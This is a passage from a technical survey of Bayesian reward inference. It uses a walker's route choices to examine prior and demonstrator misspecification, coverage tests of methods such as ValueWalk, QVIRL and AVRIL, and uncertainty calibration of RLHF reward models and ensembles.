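At w = 3 this prior carries about as much information as 80 mornings of choices, and its weight stays the same as the evidence grows. The error it causes shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of mornings, while the interval's width shrinks only as 1/√n. The error falls to one posterior standard deviation after about 5,000 mornings. With a wrong β, the error stays constant while the interval narrows, so more data makes the coverage worse. More data never reduces the error from a bad prior on G, the reward for getting home.

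The repair also requires the prior to give the true value some weight. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) relies on a standard result that the posterior mean then converges to the true value. If the observer had used a uniform prior from 0 to 2.5, which rules out w = 3, 95% of the posterior after 1,000 mornings would lie between 2.47 and 2.5. That range is about ten times narrower than the interval from a flat prior, because the probability concentrates just below the upper limit.

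An observer who compares forecasts with behaviour would notice the problem with the normal prior early, because that prior implies a detour on 18% to 38% of mornings and the walker takes it on 73%. There is no such check for G.

### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) proved the False Confidence Theorem, which Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) discuss in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*. Like fixed-reward coverage, the theorem concerns repeated data sets generated from a single fixed true value. Whenever the prior spreads its probability over a range of values, even if it is a reasonable prior, some false statement about the parameter gets a high posterior probability in nearly every data set.

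The proof uses a statement that the parameter lies outside a tiny region around its true value. For the walker, one such statement is that w differs from 3 by more than 0.01. With a flat prior and 100 mornings, the posterior gives this false statement a probability of at least 96% for almost any choices the walker makes. The statement is of no use in choosing a route, so the theorem alone is little guide to how often reward inference misleads in practice. False confidence does more harm when the prior is also centred on the wrong value. With the normal prior centred on 1, the observer is 98% sure after 100 mornings that w is below 2.5. A robot with that posterior will choose the mud over a detour of 2.5 steps, and the walker loses 0.5.

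Liu and colleagues propose calibrating the interval by simulation. For each candidate value, they simulate data and find how often the estimate lands at least as far from that value as the real estimate does. An interval's error rate is the largest such frequency on its boundary. Applied to the walker's 73 detours, this would widen the 95% interval to roughly 1.0 to 3.4, which contains the true w because 73 detours are typical of a walker with w = 3. The guarantee on the error rate holds for every prior, but only if the likelihood is right, so it would not apply to an observer with the wrong β.

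In their simulations, with 100 observations each, ordinary Bayesian inference mostly gave valid intervals for a factor-analysis model, though some were too wide. In a regression model with 20 unknowns, joint regions for all the unknowns in many cases missed the true values too often. A vague prior did not prevent overconfidence. When the true values were drawn from a fairly narrow prior, that prior gave valid regions, but a prior 50 times wider gave considerably overconfident ones.

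### Priors inherited from careless teaching

A prior often comes from earlier data about the same person. For example, a robot may learn from demonstrations and then ask the person to choose between pairs of movements, using the posterior from the demonstrations as its prior. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) points out that if the person neglected some feature while demonstrating, this prior is misleading about that feature, and the robot wastes its early questions on correcting it.

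Their method approximates the posterior with a normal distribution and edits it one group of features at a time. It keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about carefully handled features, makes the prior flat for neglected ones, and concentrates it near zero for features that seem irrelevant to the task. In simulated robot-arm tasks, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. Flattening the prior also protects against a wrong prior in the walker example, where a flat prior on w gives the interval from 2.6 to 3.5 after 100 mornings. The treatment of irrelevant features is riskier, because Merker and colleagues use a language model to judge relevance from a description of the task. If it wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the robot gets a confident prior in the wrong place.

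### Leaving the mud out of the model

Suppose the observer's reward model has only one feature, the number of extra steps, with a penalty c per step. The shortcut is worth 0 and the detour −2c, so the model's log-odds of the detour are −2βc. The walker still has w = 3 and β = 1, and still takes the detour on 73 of 100 mornings. The table shows what the observer infers from flat priors under three sets of assumptions.

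| Assumptions | 95% interval | Apparent meaning | Forecast of detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, any c | c from −0.72 to −0.28 | The walker likes walking | 73% |
| β = 1, c at least 0 | c from 0 to 0.06 | The walker doesn't mind walking | Just under 50% |
| c = 1, β at least 0 | β from 0 to 0.06 | The walker chooses at random | Just under 50% |

With c unrestricted, the estimate is −0.5 and the forecast is perfect. But if the detour grows to six steps, the observer forecasts that the walker will take it on 95% of mornings, when the walker actually takes it on 5%. A robot acting on this reward would pick the longest route available.

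Requiring c to be at least 0 prevents that mistake but causes another. No allowed value makes the detour more likely than the shortcut, so the posterior concentrates near zero. After 1,000 mornings, the interval's upper end is about 0.006. Fixing c at 1 and inferring β gives the same numbers, because the log-odds depend only on the product βc. The observer then mistakes the walker's aversion to mud for carelessness.

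### Low apparent rationality as a warning

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this collapse of β to detect missing features. The robot keeps a joint posterior over β and a list of feature weights, θ. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, then no candidate reward makes the person look rational, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Otherwise it can carry on with the joint posterior, which already discounts input that no candidate reward explains. At β = 0, every θ gives the same probability to the person's behaviour, so that behaviour doesn't change the robot's beliefs about θ.

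This protection depends on the quality of the prior it returns to and on which weights the robot allows. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ to set the scale of the reward, and in the demonstration experiments they allow no negative weights. For the walker, allowing c = −1 would let the observer explain the detours with β = 0.5 and conclude, without any warning, that the person is moderately consistent and likes walking.

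In a test of the detector, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot knew about three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, the robot inferred low values of β for every θ.

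Another experiment concerned physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Here the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so it estimates β from how much effort the push wasted:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

In this formula, u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. If someone pushes mostly sideways and happens to bring the cup slightly nearer the table, a small downward push would have brought it just as near, so β̂ is low. The sideways effort was presumably for something the robot doesn't represent.

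The robot then updates its weights by

θ_new = θ − α p (Φ_D − Φ_R),

where Φ_R holds the features of its planned path, Φ_D those of the path after the push, and α is the size of the learning step. The weights here are penalties, which explains the minus sign. The factor p lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the push looks unexplained. Standard methods set p = 1 and learn equally from every push.

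Another 12 people corrected either the height or the angle of the cup, with the robot sometimes lacking the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the arm's path closer to the intended one than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the study found no significant difference. People also reported less unwanted learning with the estimated β. Estimating β did not teach the robot the missing feature, but only led it to draw fewer wrong conclusions from the pushes. The tests relied on earlier trials in which Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct, which let them measure how β̂ differs between explained and unexplained pushes.

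### Where the warning fails

β can also be low because the person is erratic or because the Boltzmann rule describes their mistakes badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong list of features from a wrong demonstrator model. In one scenario, the robot's model included the relevant feature, distance from the table, but single demonstrations still gave unclear results. The optimal path drops straight to the table and stays just above it, whereas people lowered the cup gradually. Combining all 12 demonstrations recovered the right reward.

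Checking the forecasts would distinguish random choice from a missing feature in the walker's case. Someone choosing at random would take the detour on about 50 of 100 mornings, and the walker's 73 is more than four standard deviations away. The low β alone shows only that the model fits badly. A missing feature also never produces the outright contradiction that Freedman and colleagues describe, where a person picks an option that isn't on the robot's list, because a Boltzmann demonstrator with a finite β has some probability of choosing every available action.

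The more serious failure is a wrong feature that fits well, because the robot then gets no warning. When Bobu and colleagues had people start from a different position beside the same arm movement, some who were protecting their bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from such a demonstration, with a high β, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell once it had all 12 demonstrations.

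The same thing happens if the walker's observer has a feature for pavement, with an unknown reward s, but none for mud. The log-odds of taking a detour of length d are β(s − d), so s = 3 and β = 1 fit the walker's choices exactly at every detour length. On a dry morning, a robot with this reward still sends the walker on the two-step detour, and the walker loses 2 in reward.

Dry mornings in the data would help somewhat. Suppose half the mornings are dry, the detour takes two steps on some and three on others, and the observer ignores the weather. With many mornings, its estimates settle at s = 1.55 and β = 0.67. This β is what one might expect from a slightly careless walker, so a threshold low enough to tolerate ordinary carelessness would miss the error. Bobu and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow with more flexible rewards, which can usually be made to fit a single input, and they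 suggest collecting more varied data.

Milli and colleagues propose a different test for a robot that infers rewards from orders. A robot that fits the reward to a single order by maximum likelihood will nearly always agree with that order if its features are adequate. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, in which case the robot can simply obey. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

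The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* requests extra demonstrations of neglected features. It finds them by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations, since people keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. High variation could also mean that people are indifferent to the feature, and only the extra demonstrations can distinguish neglect from indifference. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature in the request raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while asking without an explanation lowered it by 0.018. However, the explanation always named the right feature in that study, and the method cannot ask about a feature that is not on its list.

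Giving the robot too many features is usually safer than giving it too few. Milli and colleagues find that a robot with irrelevant extra features still converges on the best behaviour, because the true reward remains among its candidates, with zero weight on the extras. But the feature values in their simulations were independent random numbers, and real features often occur together. If the walker's observer includes both mud and pavement, wet mornings determine only the sum w + s, which is about 3. With independent normal priors centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the posterior for each weight has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 7, correctly reflecting the observer's uncertainty about which feature matters. A hundred dry mornings, on which the walker takes the two-step detour about 12 times, would cut the standard deviation of s to about 0.3.

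## Testing coverage when the true reward is known

A posterior's accuracy in forecasting behaviour is only indirect evidence about the reward. Experimenters can measure how often its intervals contain the true reward only if they know that reward, so they usually simulate the demonstrator.

### How the test works

The usual test estimates prior-averaged coverage. For the walker, the experimenter repeatedly draws w from the observer's prior, simulates a hundred mornings and checks whether the observer's 90% interval contains that w. If the computation is exact and the simulation uses the observer's prior, β and choice rule, about 90% of the intervals will contain the true w. The standard error of this percentage is 3 points with a hundred repetitions and about 1 point with a thousand.

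The simulation-based calibration of Talts and colleagues uses the same simulations but ranks each true value among the posterior samples. A central 90% interval contains the true value exactly when that value ranks between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the ranks give the coverage at every level. They also reveal errors that coverage at a single level can miss. For example, if an observer's estimates are typically one standard deviation too low and its posterior is 39% too wide, the 90% intervals still have 90% coverage, but the true value lies above the posterior median in 84% of runs.

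The test is slow for reward inference because each repetition needs a complete posterior. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues introduced a faster sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes Q-values and computes the reward in a single step by subtracting the discounted value of the next state, whereas PolicyWalk proposes a reward and has to plan to find its Q-values. In a grid world with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.77, so a hundred repetitions with a hundred such samples each would take about four weeks with PolicyWalk and two hours with ValueWalk. In a 3-by-3 grid, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two samplers' posteriors for any of the nine rewards, which is good evidence that both compute the right distribution.

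### A hundred random grid worlds

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested the coverage of two faster methods, using ValueWalk as the reference. Their own method, QVIRL, fits a normal distribution to the Q-values and derives the rewards from it. AVRIL, by Chan and van der Schaar, relies on a single estimate of the Q-values.

They generated 100 random 8-by-8 grids and drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. In each grid, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the learner saw at most 25 choices in a grid of 64 squares. The learner knew the transition probabilities, assumed β = 2 and used the same normal prior. The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals for each square's reward and for the demonstrator's action probabilities. Log density is the log of the posterior density at the true reward,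 so higher is better. The last column gives the return of the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward, scaled so that a random policy earns 0 and the optimal policy earns 100.

| Method | Coverage of rewards | Coverage of action probabilities | Log density of the true reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 | 71 |
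| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 | −22 |

AVRIL's reward intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. If they were centred correctly, this would mean that they were only about 43% as wide as they should be. But they were also off-centre, because AVRIL's averages lay too close to the prior mean.

Good coverage is fairly easy to achieve in this test because, with so few choices, most squares' posteriors remain close to the prior. A program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would produce intervals with 90% coverage and, if log density is read as an average per square, would score about −2.52 on that measure. It would then beat AVRIL on both measures, and ValueWalk would beat it by only 0.09 in log density.

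The coverage figures are also averages over squares. Episodes ended at the 10% of squares with the highest rewards. The learner knew which squares were terminal, but its prior did not connect this with high reward. Before any demonstrations, the prior's 90% interval contains the true reward for only half of these goal squares and about 94% of the others, which averages to 90% overall. Coverage could therefore be poor on the squares that matter most for planning. The prior's failure to link terminal squares with high reward may also explain why ValueWalk's coverage is 88.8%, three standard errors below 90%, although ValueWalk's smoothing of the choice of the best action could also have a small effect.

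Apart from that detail, the learner's assumptions were all true, so the test measures the error from approximate computation. It cannot show how any of the three methods behaves when the demonstrator model, the prior or β is wrong.

### Why AVRIL's posterior collapses

For each recorded step from state s to s′, AVRIL maximises the sum of three terms:

log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

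Here q is the normal distribution that AVRIL fits to the reward, and Q is its single estimate of the Q-values. The first term fits Q to the demonstrator's action, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The last bracket is the reward that Q implies, and λ sets how strongly q is pulled toward it. Many Q-functions would explain the demonstrations, and an exact posterior spreads over the rewards that all of them imply. AVRIL has only one, so the last term pushes q to concentrate around a single value. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that no single standard Q-function can reflect the whole distribution over rewards.

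The width of q then depends mostly on λ. If the implied reward lies near the centre of q, the sum is largest when the variance of q is (1 − λ) times the prior variance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. For example, if the prior on w has a standard deviation of 10 and λ = 0.5, the posterior standard deviation is about 7, whether the observer has watched a hundred mornings or ten thousand. The correct standard deviations are 0.23 and 0.023, and to match them the designer would have to set λ to 0.9995 and 0.999995 respectively.

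This calculation assumes that each reward enters the second and third terms equally often. In a version that Bajgar and colleagues adapted to use the transition probabilities, the collapse came at much smaller values of λ. They tried it on a 3-by-3 grid with a goal worth 100, a hazard worth −30 and a prior standard deviation of 66:

| λ | AVRIL's posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost the same as the prior |
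| 0.2 | Standard deviation below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where ValueWalk's was between 40 and 64 |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of the nine states |

Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ. For the 100 grids, Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk's posterior on ten extra grids. The 52% coverage therefore came from favourable tuning that isn't possible in an environment too large for ValueWalk.

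QVIRL avoids this problem in small worlds because it keeps a distribution over the Q-values, including the correlations between them, and passes that uncertainty on to the rewards. In larger environments, where there are too many states to list, Bajgar and colleagues can evaluate the distance from the prior only on batches of sampled states. They multiply it by a weight that they have to set themselves, because Bayes' theorem no longer determines it. They used this version on a simulated lunar lander, a driving simulator and two Atari games but didn't measure coverage there, so the 90% figure applies only to the 64-square grids.

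### What held-out actions can reveal

Outside small simulations, researchers usually test reward inference by checking how well it predicts actions withheld from the learner. Chan and van der Schaar did this with intensive-care records, where the clinicians' true reward is unknown, and AVRIL predicted ventilator and antibiotic decisions as well as or better than the alternatives. They also plotted AVRIL's uncertainty in a small grid world, where it was largest in the squares the demonstrator seldom visited. A posterior can show this sensible pattern and still be several times too narrow everywhere.

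The results on the hundred grids show that comparing predicted actions is a weak check on the reward. Bajgar and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each method's predicted action probabilities and ValueWalk's, where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.207 for QVIRL and 0.250 for AVRIL, so the two looked almost equally good, but QVIRL's policy earned 71 and AVRIL's did worse than random.

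Held-out actions are better at exposing overconfident forecasts. In Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 lunar lander tests, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's next action was about −10 when it had few demonstrations. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%, compared with 25% for guessing evenly among the four actions. With more demonstrations, ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more definite, as a Bayesian method's should, while AVRIL's tended to become less definite.

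In the Atari game Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 and IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single Q-function, scored 20.0. Their log-probabilities for held-out actions were very different, at −2.1 and −12.4. If these are averages per action, both methods were overconfident about what the expert would do next, because guessing evenly among Pong's six actions would give −1.8.

Even perfect forecasts would not determine the reward, because walkers A and B have different values of w but make identical choices, including in the held-out data. A simulation can at least test forecasts at junctions missing from the learner's data and compare them with the demonstrator's actual probabilities, which real records do not contain.

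### How often bounds on the loss hold

A robot's user may care less about the reward itself than about a bound on regret, such as "this policy loses at most 0.3". Brown and Niekum compute each such bound from 495 rewards sampled from the posterior. To be 95% confident of covering the posterior's 95th percentile, they use the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st, which is the sample's 95th percentile. If the posterior is right, this bound should exceed the true loss in at least 95% of worlds. It did so in 98% of 200 random grid worlds, which is within sampling error of that target, and the bound at the 99th percentile never failed.

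They also evaluated deliberately worsened versions of the optimal policy, with a worse action substituted in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With nine demonstrations, the bounds still held more than 95% of the time. With one demonstration, they held less often as more actions were changed, except at the 99th percentile. Some decline is to be expected even from an exact posterior, because its guarantee covers policies chosen using only the demonstrations, and these policies were chosen using the true reward.

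Brown and Niekum's bounds often failed at β = 50 when the demonstrator acted at random on a fifth of its moves. With four actions and one best choice, the odds of this demonstrator taking the best action over any other are 17 to 1 in every state, regardless of how much the Q-values differ. The Boltzmann rule gives those odds with β = 28 when the Q-values differ by 0.1, but with β = 2.8 when they differ by 1, so no single β describes this demonstrator. At β = 50, the rule gives odds of less than one in ten billion for a random slip to an action whose Q-value is 0.5 below the best, so the sampler moves toward rewards that make the slip a good move.

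Their implementation deleted repeated state-action pairs, which may have made this worse. They did this because they found the inference sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. Deleting repeats does little harm if the demonstrator is optimal and always does the same thing, but for a noisy demonstrator it removes the evidence about which action is usual. The walker's 73 detours and 27 shortcuts would become one of each, and the estimate of w would move from 3 to 2.

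Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the bound to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. The robot asks about the situation where its 95% bound on the loss is highest, and stops when the highest bound falls below a chosen limit. They tested the bound on a simulated table-setting task, in which the robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon. Averaged over 100 trials, the bound stayed above the largest placement error in 200 test arrangements and became tighter with each demonstration. The average doesn't show how often the bound failed in individual trials, and the demonstrations came from synthetic rewards.

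This rule stops the robot too early when its model is wrong. Suppose the robot must choose a route when the detour takes 3.5 steps, the walker has w = 4 and β = 0.5, and the robot assumes β = 1. After about 55 mornings at d = 2, the robot's 95% bound on the loss from choosing the mud reaches zero, so it stops asking, even though the true loss is 0.5 every time.

Another decision-level check compares a policy's expected return under the posterior with the return it earns under the true reward. In the hundred grids, ValueWalk's policy had an expected return of 112 under its posterior but earned 75. The posterior may be seriously overoptimistic, but part of the difference may come from how the returns are scaled. Bajgar and colleagues divide the returns in each grid by the true gap between the optimal and the random policy. This gap is large in a grid with unusually high true rewards, so the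 scaling shrinks the earned return where it is highest, while the posterior's expectation rises less. Comparing unscaled returns would show how much overoptimism remains.

### A grid of true and assumed demonstrators

None of these studies measures how often reward intervals contain the truth when the demonstrator model is wrong. Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong values of β but scored only its action probabilities. Brown and Niekum's test with a noisy demonstrator comes closest, but it counts how often a bound on the loss fails.

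The missing experiment differs only slightly from the standard one. The experimenter simulates several kinds of demonstrator, analyses the data from each under several assumed models, and reports the coverage for every pair. The table shows what the results might look like for the walker, with w spread evenly between 0 and 4 and an observer who has a flat prior and sees 100 mornings at d = 2. Each entry is the approximate coverage of 90% intervals for w, calculated by treating the posterior as normal. This approximation is rough for walkers who nearly always take the same route.

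| How the walker really chooses | Observer assumes β = 0.5 | Observer assumes β = 1 | Observer assumes β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 90% | 34% | 11% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 38% | 90% | 17% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 12% | 23% | 90% |
| β = 1, but overlooks the pavement half the time | Under 1% | 7% | 21% |

Coverage of w reaches 90% only in the three cells where the model is right. These cells correspond to the test on the hundred grids and would reveal errors in the computation. In the other cells, coverage falls with more data, and the 34% drops to about 10% after 1,000 mornings. Coverage also varies widely between walkers. In the 34% cell, it is about 90% when w is near 2 and below 1% when w is near 0 or 4. In the last row, coverage is highest when the observer assumes too high a β, because for walkers who don't much mind the mud, that error partly cancels the effect of the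 overlooked pavement. By contrast, the intervals for the probability of a detour at d = 2 have about 90% coverage in all twelve cells, since a model with one free number can match any detour rate.

A full version would add observers who infer β or a bias along with the reward, and demonstrators with the biases that Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated. It would use several detour lengths and record, for each pair of observer and demonstrator, coverage of the reward, coverage of forecasts at a length the observer hasn't seen, and how often a bound on the loss holds. It should use a sampler such as ValueWalk in worlds small enough to solve, because otherwise low coverage could come from the approximation or the wrong model. Rewards that the demonstrations cannot identify, such as G, need their own rows, in which the demonstrators' values of G come from a different distribution than the observer's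 prior.

Coverage can also be tested with real people if the experimenter assigns the reward. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people each pursued five reward functions shown on a screen, which gives 35 trials with a known reward. If the trials were independent and true coverage were 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a failure as large as AVRIL's. But someone following instructions on a screen may make different mistakes from someone pursuing what they want, so good coverage in this test would not guarantee good coverage for a walker choosing a route to work.

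## Calibration of reward ensembles and Bayesian reward models learned from comparisons

Experimenters can check coverage against a known reward only in small simulated worlds. The most widely used reward models score language models' answers, for which nobody knows the true reward, and they learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network learns a reward that explains many thousands of these picks. Developers then train the language model to earn more of that reward.

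### From demonstrations to comparisons

Most of these models assume a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. The walker's choice between mud and pavement has this form when β = 1, and the probability of the detour is then σ(w − d).

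Comparisons avoid two of the problems with demonstrations. The observer does not have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, and it knows which options the person had because it supplied them. Uneven attention remains a problem, and an unknown β still leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so training sets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

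### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Computing an exact posterior over the weights of a large network is infeasible, so researchers use approximations. A Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution there that matches the posterior's curvature. The standard deviation of 0.23 for the walker's w came from a Laplace approximation. Dropout switches off random units of a single network at each prediction, and the variation between predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. A reward ensemble consists of several models trained separately, usually from different random starting weights and sometimes on different random resamples of the data.

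On the walk home, the choices determine w but carry no information about G, the reward for getting home. The table shows what each method would give for w and G if β is known, the prior on G has a standard deviation of 10, and the ensemble's starting values for G have the same spread.

| Method | Standard deviation of w, 100 choices | Standard deviation of w, 10,000 choices | Standard deviation of G |
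|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.23 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Ensemble with random starts only | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ensemble with random starts and resampled data | 0.23 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | A third of its starting value |

An ensemble trained on the same data from random starts has no spread in w, because the likelihood has a single peak and every member converges to it. Training never changes G, so the spread of its starting values acts as the prior. Resampling the data adds spread in w that approximates how much the estimate would vary from one data set to the next. In large samples, that variation equals the posterior's width if the model is right. Dropout's spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weight, so it stays at 1.0 no matter how many choices the walker makes.

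In this sense an ensemble approximates a posterior, but only the one under its members' shared assumptions. If every member assumes the same wrong β, their estimates of w will all be close to the same wrong value. Ensemble members usually share much more than β, including the network's design and often its pretrained weights.

### A constant that comparisons leave free

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison, so each ensemble member can learn a different constant. Suppose 20 models all give the pavement a reward about 1 higher than the mud's, with a spread of 0.23 in that difference, but their constants have a standard deviation of 5. The reward for each route then has a standard deviation of about 5 across the ensemble. The intervals for the two routes overlap almost completely, even though every model ranks the pavement higher.

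Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that taking the median or the minimum of such rewards is meaningless. To fix this, they add a small training penalty on the square of r(x, y) + r(x, y′), which pushes the two rewards in each comparison towards opposite sides of zero. For the walker, the rewards move to about +0.5 and −0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.11. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

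Centring is harmless when the task is to choose between answers to one prompt. But it hides the fact that the constant is unknown, much as forcing the feature weights to add up to 10 gave a precise but arbitrary value of G. If a robot had to decide between going home and staying near work, the small spread of the centred rewards would be no evidence about which is better.

### Expected calibration error and bound calibration error

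The usual measure of predictive calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with what happened:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) |f_m − p_m|, where m runs over the bins.

Here n_m of the n forecasts fall in bin m, p_m is their average, and f_m is the share of those comparisons in which the forecast preference occurred. Suppose an observer forecasts the probability that the walker will take a detour. In one bin, 60 forecasts average 73% and the walker takes 44 detours. In the other, 40 forecasts average 90% and the walker takes 32. The first bin is off by less than 0.01 and the second by 0.1, so the ECE is about 0.04.

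*RewardUQ* extends the idea to intervals. Each method gives an upper and a lower reward for every answer. The upper bound on the probability that y beats y′ uses the upper reward for y and the lower reward for y′, and the lower bound does the reverse. For the centred walker ensemble, intervals of two standard deviations give 63% and 81% around the forecast of 73%. The expected bound calibration error is

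EBCE = Σ_m (n_m / n) max(l_m − f_m, 0),

where the bins now group the lower bounds and l_m is their average in bin m. Only lower bounds that are too high count as errors. Upper bounds give the same total, because an upper bound of 81% for the pavement is also a lower bound of 19% for the mud.

A model can score perfectly on both measures without learning anything. *RewardUQ* includes each test comparison twice, once in each order, so a model that predicts 50% for every comparison has an ECE and an EBCE of zero. Bounds of 0% and 100% also give an EBCE of zero. Binning also hides errors. Suppose a model gives a lower bound of 70% for many comparisons, and the true probability is 60% for half of them and 80% for the rest. The frequency in that bin is 70%, so the EBCE is zero, although half of the bounds are wrong. A low EBCE is therefore much weaker evidence than good coverage is.

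Neither the ECE nor the EBCE can detect the wrong β at d = 2, where the observer's forecasts are right. At d = 3.5 the observer forecasts that the walker will take the detour on 38% of mornings, with an upper bound of 49%, but the walker takes it on 56%. This gives an ECE of 0.18 and an EBCE of 0.07, so both measures can detect a wrong reward if the test comparisons differ from the training ones in a way that makes the forecasts wrong.

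### Four methods on the same benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of adding uncertainty to a reward model built on a pretrained language model.

| Method | Parts that training changes | Source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 small networks that read the frozen language model's internal representation of the text | Spread of the 20 rewards |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 adapters, each a small set of extra weights throughout the language model | Spread of the 8 rewards |
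| Dropout | The language model itself, whose reward for an answer depends on how much likelier training has made that answer | Spread over 20 random masks |
| Bayesian linear layer | One layer on top of the frozen language model | Laplace approximation |

The researchers trained each method on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and the set for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. They started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and from versions with up to 8 billion weights that had already learned from about 26 million comparisons. Because of the computation required, they ran the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion weights.

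All four methods were reasonably well calibrated on RewardBench. After training on UltraFeedback, the models built from general-purpose models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. An ECE of 0.1 means that forecasts are off by 10 percentage points on average. The small models mostly gave forecasts near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their forecasts were further from 50%. Across all settings, the EBCE was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the general-purpose model with 32 billion weights. The researchers had discarded any training settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on UltraFeedback's validation data, which probably improved the results a little.

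The Bayesian linear layer ranked highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when it had already learned to predict preferences, and did worse than adapters and dropout when it had not. Gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

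These rankings depend on a score that the researchers devised. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

*RewardUQ* gives an example in which two sets of counts get the same score under a variant that replaces 0.2 with 0. The table applies the score used, with 0.2, to the same counts and adds a model that reports no uncertainty.

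| Model | Right predictions: confident, unsure | Wrong predictions: confident, unsure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40, 60 | 2, 8 | 0.33 |
| Bolder | 70, 30 | 5, 5 | 0.52 |
| No uncertainty | 100, 0 | 10, 0 | 0.65 |

The model without any uncertainty ranks first, so a high rank can come from accurate rewards with narrow intervals, whether or not the intervals indicate where the errors are.

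The Bayesian linear layer's intervals for the reward are probably much too narrow. The Laplace formula weights each comparison by p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out this weight to save computation, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Its intervals also extend only half a standard deviation either way. For the walker, leaving out the weight would reduce the standard deviation of w after 100 choices from 0.23 to 0.10, and the interval would run from 2.95 to 3.05. Such intervals would contain the true w only about 18% of the time, even with the right model of the walker. The EBCE could still be small, because overestimates and underestimates cancel within each bin.

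### Whether the spread tracks the error

The members of a useful ensemble should disagree most where their average is most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They built each member by copying a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with random weights and fine-tuning the whole network on a random half of the comparisons, counted double. The ensemble's forecasts were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

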